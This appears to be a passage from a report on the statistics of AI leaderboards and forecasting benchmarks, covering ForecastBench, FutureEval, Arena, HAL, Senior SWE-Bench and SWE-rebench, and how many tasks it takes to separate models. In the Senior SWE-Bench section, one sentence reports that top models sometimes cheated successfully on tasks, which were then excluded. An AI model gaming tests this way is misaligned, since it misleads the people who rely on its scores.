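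Without correction, Cassi and the superforecasters beat the market with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017, respectively. Dominus argues that these two need no correction because other people had singled them out weeks earlier. This argument is reasonable for the superforecasters, who have been the human reference since 2024, but less convincing for Cassi. The institute singled out Cassi because it had the top AI score, and the August test reused the outcomes behind that score, so the winner's curse still applies.

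Access to the market price greatly affects a model's position. The institute runs its own baseline models with and without the price in the prompt. The median index was 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, barely above the 50 that a model would score by always answering 50%. A developer could therefore move an entry far up the leaderboard by adding a price feed, without changing the underlying model.

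Dominus also found that the adjustment doesn't treat easy and hard questions quite fairly, because the average forecaster does best relative to the market where the market is least certain. The average forecaster's score relative to the market differed by 0.035 between the most and least certain groups of questions, twice the superforecasters' lead over the market. Among the strongest 90 entries, the difference was only 0.013. Correcting for the mix of questions the superforecasters answered would change their score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179, so this bias doesn't explain their result.

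### An index that fell while the forecasts stayed the same

Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6. They had made no new forecasts, and their adjusted score was still about −0.0173. The average difficulty that the institute adds to every score had risen by 37%, from 0.056 to 0.077, as outcomes came in on harder questions:

April: 100 × (1 − √(0.0561 − 0.0173)) = 80.3

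August: 100 × (1 − √(0.0769 − 0.0173)) = 75.6

A reader who compared the two tables could easily conclude that the superforecasters had become worse. The same shift makes progress by AI systems look smaller than it was. The AI system closest to the superforecasters scored 75.8 in April, which converts to an adjusted score of about +0.002, slightly worse than the market. Cassi scored 76.6 in August, less than one point higher, but its score would have been 81.5 on April's scale.

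The rising difficulty can't have caused Cassi to overtake the superforecasters on market questions, because the institute adds the same number to both scores. But it could change the overall ranking, because the overall index averages the market and dataset indexes, and rising difficulty shrinks the gaps in the market index. It reduced the superforecasters' lead over the due-date price from 4.0 points to 3.3. A forecaster that matched that price on market questions and beat the superforecasters by 3.6 points on dataset questions would have ranked below them overall in April and above them in August, even if neither's accuracy relative to the market had changed.

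The adjusted scores are therefore better for comparing results from different dates. They can still change on the institute's separate baseline leaderboard, which estimates the difficulty of market questions from the entrants' own results. Over five days in August, all 2,987 of that leaderboard's difficulty estimates for market questions changed, while none changed on the main leaderboard.

### FutureEval

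The forecasting platform Metaculus runs FutureEval, a series of tournaments in which AI bots compete with one another and with a team of ten professional forecasters. Everyone answers questions from the same season, so comparing them requires much less extrapolation than on ForecastBench.

In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast on 297 scored questions. The top ten had average scores between 13.2 and 18.9, where 0 is the average entrant's score, and their 95% intervals were about 8.5 points wide. Metaculus concluded that none of the ten stood out clearly. If the two scores' errors are independent, the gap between the highest and lowest of these averages is about 2.1 standard errors, which would not be statistically significant after correcting for the 45 possible pairwise comparisons among the ten bots.

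The order also depends on scoring choices. Metaculus ranks bots by total score to discourage skipping questions. The bot Preseen-Chestnut came fifth but would have come second by average score. Metaculus also gives less weight to some questions whose outcomes are likely to be related. Without those weights, the eighth- and tenth-place bots would have swapped positions.

Outside developers may update their bots during a season, so a bot's name doesn't guarantee a fixed model either. Metaculus keeps its own bots unchanged and gives them all the same prompt, so they offer a cleaner comparison of models. At high reasoning effort, the GPT-5.1 bot scored 11.3 and the newer GPT-5.2 bot scored 8.6. At standard effort, GPT-5.2 led 6.5 to 4.6. Both gaps are small compared with the intervals, so neither order is reliable.

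For the comparison with professionals, Metaculus combines the forecasts of the ten best bots into one. It picks them using questions that the professionals don't answer and then compares the teams on separate questions, so the winner's curse doesn't inflate the bots' result. On a yes-or-no question the score is

head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability for the actual outcome / professionals' probability for it)

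A score of −20 means the bots gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. The averages in the table come from Metaculus and, for the summer, from Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026). The last column shows each change divided by its standard error, following the test for a change between two windows.

| Season | Bots' average score against professionals | 95% interval | Change | Change in standard errors |
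|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | – | – |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | +2.4 | 0.3 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | −8.8 | −1.2 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | −2.3 | −0.3 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 | +18.8 | 4.0 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 | +1.0 | 0.3 |

The summer interval follows from Wilson's two-sided p-value of 0.935, which implies a standard error of about 3.2 points.

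Only the improvement between Q2 2025 and spring 2026 exceeds the noise, and it does so easily, even after correction for five comparisons. The apparent decline over the first four seasons could be chance, since a constant gap of about 15 points fits all four results. The change from spring to summer is far too small to count as progress (Wilson gives a p-value of 0.784).

A different mix of questions also explains little of the big improvement. The bots did worst on multiple-choice questions in Q2 2025, and spring had fewer of them, but reweighting the Q2 results to the spring mix only moves the gap from −20.0 to −18.7. The mix matters more for comparisons with 2024, when all the questions were yes-or-no. The spring result is only 1.8 standard errors better than Q3 2024 and 1.4 better than Q4 2024. Pooling the two 2026 seasons and the two 2024 seasons raises the difference to 2.3 standard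 errors. The evidence that bots have gained on professionals since 2024 is therefore fairly good, but much weaker than the jump from Q2 2025 suggests.

Two teams can have similar average scores even if one wins more questions. In spring the professionals did better on 64% of the 99 shared questions, but the bots' wins were often larger, and the professionals' average lead was not significant. If each team were equally likely to win any given question, wins would be split that unevenly only about one time in a hundred.

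Comparisons between individuals are much noisier. Nine of the ten professionals ranked above every bot in spring, but only four did in summer. The ninth professional in spring averaged 20.57 points per question and the best bot 20.49, with intervals of at least 12 points around each, so a few outcomes could have changed the count. Preseen-Chestnut's average of 23.2 would have put it fifth on the same table, but it ranked 15th because it answered only 71 of the 99 questions.

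A bot's position over several seasons also depends heavily on who else enters. Metaculus's bot using GPT-4o came 4th in Q3 2024, then 17th of 44, 44th of 45 and 82nd of 96. Metaculus treats this as some evidence that the other bots had improved, but warns that ranks are a poor measure of progress. New entrants change them, and both the prompt and the GPT-4o model had changed slightly over that period. Its bot using Claude 3.5 Sonnet came 13th, 42nd, 34th and 54th in the same four seasons.

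## What to publish beside each rank, and how many tasks it takes

Live leaderboards differ widely in how much uncertainty they report, and their intervals can mean quite different things.

### Arena's rank spread

Arena gives each model a unique rank, based on its score from people's votes, and a "rank spread". LMArena, as the site was then called, defined the spread using the models' score intervals:

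best rank = 1 + the number of rivals whose whole interval lies above the model's

worst rank = 1 + the number of rivals whose interval reaches above the bottom of the model's

In November 2026 the leading model on Arena's text leaderboard scored 1,526 ± 10, so the lower end of its interval was 1,516. Only two other models had intervals that extended above 1,516, so its rank spread was 1 to 3.

The rule is conservative for any single pair of models. A model's best rank is the one it would have if its true score were at the top of its interval and every rival's were at the bottom, which is very unlikely. The rule requires a gap 41% larger than an uncorrected test would when the two scores are equally precise, but only 25% larger when one has a margin of 10 points and the other 3.

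The rule is less cautious across a whole table because it doesn't correct for the number of comparisons. On a leaderboard with shared tasks, it would also lose the benefit of pairing, and every model in the five-model example would have a spread of 1 to 5.

LMArena also wrote that two models are tied if their rank spreads overlap, which is sometimes wrong. In November the first-ranked model had a spread of 1–3 and the fourth-ranked had 3–10, so both could be third. Yet their score intervals, 1,516–1,536 and 1,501–1,513, don't overlap. Tie bands built from shared positions have the same problem.

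The rank spread is still much better than LMArena's old practice of printing only the best possible rank, which favoured models with few votes. Two models in the November table both score 1,474. One has 3,896 votes and a spread of 19–63, and the other has 37,245 votes and a spread of 28–57. The old rule would have ranked the first 19th and the second 28th, purely because the first model's score was less certain.

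Many visitors may never see the spread. Arena redesigned its overview page in September 2026, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. By 22 November, the page listed plain ranks and scores without intervals (Arena, 2026). It put Gemini 4 Carbon "7 points above rank 2", although the leader's margin in the full table that month was 10 points. Gemini 4 Neon and Meta's Muse Wonder ranked third and fourth, although both had 1,512 points.

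### HAL's minimum and maximum

Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) compares AI agents on several benchmarks, including *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, which has 50 tasks and 33 entries. HAL's "confidence intervals" for this benchmark are the lowest and highest scores across an entry's runs. Only two entries have more than one run, so the other 31, including the leader at 72%, have no interval.

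The range between two runs' scores is a poor confidence interval. Even for the same 50 tasks, it contains the agent's typical score only about half the time, because both runs are as likely to fall on the same side of that score as on opposite sides. The range also widens as the operator adds runs, whereas a confidence interval for the average should narrow.

More importantly, the range leaves out task-sampling noise. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 24% in both runs, so the page shows an interval of "-0.00/+0.00". A single run with 12 successes on 50 tasks has a 95% Wilson interval of 14% to 37%, and a second run would narrow it only slightly.

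Claude Opus 4.1, the other entry with two runs, scored 54% and 68%. The benchmark's page gives the average, 61%, and ranks the entry third. The front page of Princeton University's *HAL* ranks it second at 68%, the better of its two runs. Using the best run favors entries with more attempts. Princeton has since paused adding new models to HAL and is working on measures of reliability.

An accurate label would solve part of the problem. DeepSWE, another coding leaderboard, runs each entry four times and labels its interval "run-to-run", so readers at least know what it covers. Epoch AI includes this interval in its data export but not in its chart of the results.

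### Senior SWE-Bench's three-way tie

*Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol share the top score of 34.7%. Each solved 33 of the 95 scored tasks to the leaderboard's standard of taste. The table still numbers them first, second and third, breaking the tie by the share of tasks each solved at least once in three trials. This tie-breaker measures something different from the main score, so a shared first place would be clearer.

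The three models solved quite different tasks. Together they solved 55, but all three solved only 13 of those. Only one or two of the models solved each of the other 42, so two of the three possible pairs disagree on each of these tasks. An average pair therefore disagrees on 28 tasks, or 29% of the full set. This gives the gap between two of these models a standard error of about 5.6 points, so either could really be 11 points better than the other.

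Ehrenberg writes that the top three models "stand alone", more than 4 points ahead of the rest. The fourth model, Claude Opus 4.8, solved 29 tasks. If its task results differ from the top three's as often as theirs differ from one another's, the lead is only about 0.8 standard errors.

Although the operators now run three trials per model, the scores of the top five all match whole numbers of tasks. This suggests that the main score still comes from one trial, in which case the new trials don't make it more precise. They do help reduce the number of excluded tasks, which fell from 12 to five. The operators exclude any task on which a top model cheated successfully, and with three trials they have more chances to observe an honest attempt.

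The new panel of judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, gives scores about 4% lower on average than the single judge did. A model's scores from before and after the July 2026 refresh are therefore not comparable. The operators archive the old results, so readers can compare models within each version.

### How readers interpret intervals

Readers can misinterpret even a correct interval. Hullman, Resnick and Adar (2015), in *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots*, showed 96 people two averages, A and B, with error bars and asked how often a measurement of B would be higher than one of A. The right answer was about 75%, but most people guessed 20% or 25%.

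The error bars in that experiment showed the spread of individual measurements, so the result doesn't apply directly to score intervals. But the experiment concerned the kind of question leaderboard readers ask about how likely one model is to finish above another.

Other participants saw an animation that showed a new random draw every 0.4 seconds. They were much more accurate than the error-bar group when comparing two or three quantities, and about as accurate on most questions about one. A leaderboard could do the same by ranking the models on a new bootstrap sample in each frame. In the five-model example, someone who watched 20 frames would see A above B in about 15 of them. Those eight seconds give only a rough estimate, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points, but they show that the order isn't settled.

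Readers can also think a difference is large just because it is certain. *Dispersion vs Disparity* (2022) cites an experiment by Hofman and colleagues in which people who saw confidence intervals overestimated effects compared with people who saw intervals showing the spread of individual outcomes. In the five-model example, A is clearly better than E, but the two get the same result on 82% of tasks. An operator can prevent this mistake by printing how many tasks only A solved (30) and how many only E solved (6).

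Intervals don't seem to slow readers down much. In *Communicating Data Quality in On-Demand Curation* (2016), people ranked products using tables with uncertain values. They took about as long with confidence intervals as with other ways of showing uncertainty, and the slowest trials had no uncertainty. Their rankings matched a reference order 89% of the time with intervals and 85% with exact values. The intervals were too narrow to create much doubt about the order, so this doesn't show that people ignore wide ones.

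Elaborate charts may not suit a long table. Participants in *Can visualization alleviate dichotomous thinking?* (2020) said that ordinary confidence intervals were quick to read and worked well for many comparisons, but that violin plots, which show the whole shape of a distribution, give information these intervals leave out. A leaderboard with hundreds of models could use ordinary intervals in the main table and put violin plots on each model's own page.

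### The case for a single number

The strongest reason to print only a score is that readers need a clear answer. Someone who has to choose between models of equal price and speed should usually choose the one with the highest score, however wide its interval. Intervals also take up space, and the experiments above show that people misread them.

In *How Data Journalists Visualize Uncertainty*, Garro, Wisbar and colleagues (2026) report similar arguments from a workshop with 11 data journalists, who worried about the extra work, about readers misunderstanding the charts and about losing a story's clear message. *Funnel plots for visualizing uncertainty in the research performance of institutions* (2018) reports that the most popular yearly university league tables also gave no indication of uncertainty, although the Leiden Ranking did.

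Choices between models usually involve price or speed. A company deciding whether to pay twice as much for the first-placed model needs to know whether its lead over the third could be luck. Without an interval, readers have to guess how reliable the order is, and unique ranks encourage them to overestimate it. Developers also advertise first places, so a false distinction can mislead people who never study the table.

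Printing a range next to the score seems unlikely to reduce trust much. Garro and colleagues cite evidence that a numerical range beside an estimate doesn't reduce trust, while expressing uncertainty in words can make the information seem slightly less reliable. One of the journalists suggested giving the average first and the range in brackets. This also works well for leaderboards, because readers who want a single number can still find it immediately.

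### Choosing what to print

A score interval shows how well a model might do on similar tasks, and it stays the same when other models join. A rank interval shows where the model could stand among the current entries, so it can change when the list does. Readers use leaderboards for both purposes, so an operator should print both intervals, along with paired differences for anyone comparing two models.

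Stating the confidence level clearly matters more than which level is chosen. An 80% interval for A's score runs from 60% to 68%, and a 95% interval from 57% to 71%. In a table of 50 models, an average of about ten of the 80% intervals would not contain the true score. 95% is a better default because many readers treat anything outside the interval as impossible. Even Arena's help page describes the rank spread as the "range of possible ranks".

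Most leaderboards would probably do best to give all models in a tie band the same rank and publish the rank intervals beside it, since the bands alone create sharp boundaries. At the least, models with identical scores should share a rank. In February 2026, SWE-rebench gave ranks 3, 4 and 5 to three entries that all scored 62.8%.

Some operators might list the models in each band alphabetically, so that nobody reads meaning into the order. This works for a band of three or four, but in a large band, such as the top 19 entries on SWE-bench Verified after Holm's correction, it would discard useful evidence by hiding which entry scored best. It would also give developers a reason to choose names that come early in the alphabet. Sorting by score and printing the same rank for the whole band keeps the evidence without overstating it.

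### A specimen entry

This is how a leaderboard could present model A from the five-model example, with invented dates for the window:

| Item | Entry for model A |
|---|---|
| Score | 64% (95% interval: 57–71%) |
| Rank | Joint first (95% rank interval: 1–3) |
| Band | A, B and C |
| Lead over B | 2 points (95% interval: −4 to +8) |
| Tasks scored | 200 |
| Runs per task | 1 |
| Window | 1 September to 30 November 2026 |
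| What the intervals cover | The choice of tasks and variation between runs. They do not cover contamination, faulty tests or changes in the kind of task. |
| Method for ranks | Paired tests with Holm's correction; 95% confidence that all five rank intervals are right |

With one run per task, the usual standard error already includes run noise, because each result depends on both the choice of task and random variation in the run. An operator who calculates an interval only from the totals of repeated runs, as SWE-rebench does for its error column, should state in the note that the interval leaves out uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

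"Tasks scored" should be the number of tasks that counted towards the result. For Senior SWE-Bench this is 95, not 100. The window dates let readers check whether a model came out after the tasks became public.

Where space is short, "A: 64% (57–71), rank 1–3" gives the most important information. A link can lead to the rest.

### How many tasks it takes to separate two models

An operator can calculate how many tasks it takes to detect a gap of a given size. When the true gap between two models is small and they disagree on a share d of n tasks, the standard error of the measured gap is about √(d/n).

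An uncorrected test at the 5% level finds a difference when the observed gap is more than 1.96 standard errors. If the true gap were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed gap would fall short half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its centre. So the requirement is

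Δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(d/n) = 2.8 × √(d/n)

Squaring both sides and solving for n gives

n = 7.84 × d / Δ²

With 18% disagreement, detecting a 2-point gap takes about 3,500 tasks (7.84 × 0.18 / 0.02² = 3,528). Averaging repeated runs reduces that number. The last column of the table is based on the earlier assumption that a model disagrees with itself on 11.5% of tasks, so averaging five runs per model reduces d from 0.18 to an effective 0.088.

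| True gap | Tasks needed with one run | Tasks needed with five runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 14,100 | 6,900 |
| 2 points | 3,500 | 1,700 |
| 3 points | 1,600 | 770 |
| 5 points | 560 | 280 |
| 10 points | 140 | 70 |

These figures assume one pair of models chosen in advance and independent tasks. For a 2-point gap to pass the first step of Holm's correction for ten pairs would take about 6,000 tasks with one run. Comparing models that disagree more often also takes more tasks. At the 29% disagreement among Senior SWE-Bench's top three, detecting a 2-point gap would take about 5,800 tasks, and detecting a lead of four tasks in 95 would still take about 1,300.

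Live coding leaderboards have far fewer tasks. With 50 tasks and one run, the gap between two models has to be about 17 points to have an 80% chance of being detected, and with 110 tasks it has to be 11. Five runs reduce these to 12 and 8 points. On SWE-rebench in February, the top ten spanned only 5.3 points.

At 50 new tasks a month, an operator would need nearly six years to collect 3,500, or nearly three years to collect the 1,700 needed with five runs. Most of the models would be obsolete by then, so a leaderboard of fresh coding problems should report a tie when gaps are this small.

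### Larger, less frequent batches

SWE-rebench's batch for March to May 2026 had 110 tasks. According to AI-Radar, the operators plan to continue with larger batches instead of small monthly ones. Going from 57 tasks to 110 reduces the standard error of the gap between two models' scores by 28%.

The ranking will look more stable than this improvement suggests, because there are fewer updates. Suppose one model is truly 2 points better than another, and the operator runs both five times under the assumptions above. The worse model leads about 31% of the time in a monthly window of 57 tasks and 24% of the time in a quarterly window of 110. But the expected number of swaps falls from about five a year to one or two, mostly because the table changes four times a year instead of twelve.

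Larger batches also make the results less current. New models get their first scores later, and a task from March has been public for two months by the time a model comes out in May. An operator can publish a ranking based on large batches and still label each task with its month, so that readers can check the newest tasks separately. In June 2026, SWE-rebench's dataset page listed 860 tasks, divided into monthly sets.

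More data can also change what a leaderboard measures. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into comparisons between two models. The added votes narrow the intervals, but these chats have longer and harder prompts than the rest, so scores can shift because the mix of prompts has changed. Arena announced the change in its public changelog, along with corrections for two biases it had found in the new votes.

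### Minimum data before listing a model

Requiring a minimum amount of data keeps the noisiest scores off the leaderboard. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* requires at least 1,000 votes before listing a model, and usually waits for more. It also marks a score as preliminary if the votes predate the model's public release. ForecastBench's 50-day wait serves a similar purpose.

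A fixed minimum number of votes doesn't guarantee a useful rank. One model in Arena's November table has only 819 votes, possibly because Arena later filtered some out. Its score is 1,321 ± 21, and its rank spread is 71 positions (225–295). Judging by other models in the table, even 1,000 votes would give a margin of nearly 20 points.

The minimum also applies to the model as a whole, while readers may look at smaller categories. In one such category on Arena, the leader has 605 votes and a margin of error of 25 points. An operator could instead cap the margin of error in each category, at a level such as 10 points. This rule wouldn't favour models that had been lucky, because the margin depends mainly on the number of votes.

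### Publishing results for each task

A table of results by task lets anyone check the ranking. Readers can compute paired differences, use their preferred correction, group tasks by repository or leave out a task with a faulty test, none of which they can do with overall scores alone.

The table can be small. SWE-rebench's February window had 34 scored entries, 57 tasks and five runs, which makes 9,690 results, each a 1 or a 0. The operators publish runnable tasks, but rerunning everything would cost thousands of dollars. Publishing the results by task would let readers recalculate the ranking for free.

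The results must cover more than one model to be useful for comparisons. Stanford's AIMS Lab includes SWE-rebench in a database of results by task, but the SWE-rebench entry has 6,271 tasks and only one agent. Readers can use it to study which tasks are difficult, but not to compare agents.

HAL's reporting of per-task results is better than its reporting of intervals. It charts each agent's success on each task, and Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) released the agents' full logs, which contain 2.5 billion tokens, with *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. Princeton University encrypts the logs so that web scrapers can't easily collect them and contaminate the tests. An operator that wants to keep its tasks private can publish the results under anonymous task numbers, with a code showing which tasks share a repository so that others can still account for clustering.

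Outsiders can check Arena's method, but they can't fully reproduce its current ranks. LMArena's *Arena-Rank* is free software for calculating the scores and intervals, and its example uses a public set of about 140,000 votes. The November 2026 leaderboard was based on 9.2 million votes, and Arena releases only a fraction of its data.
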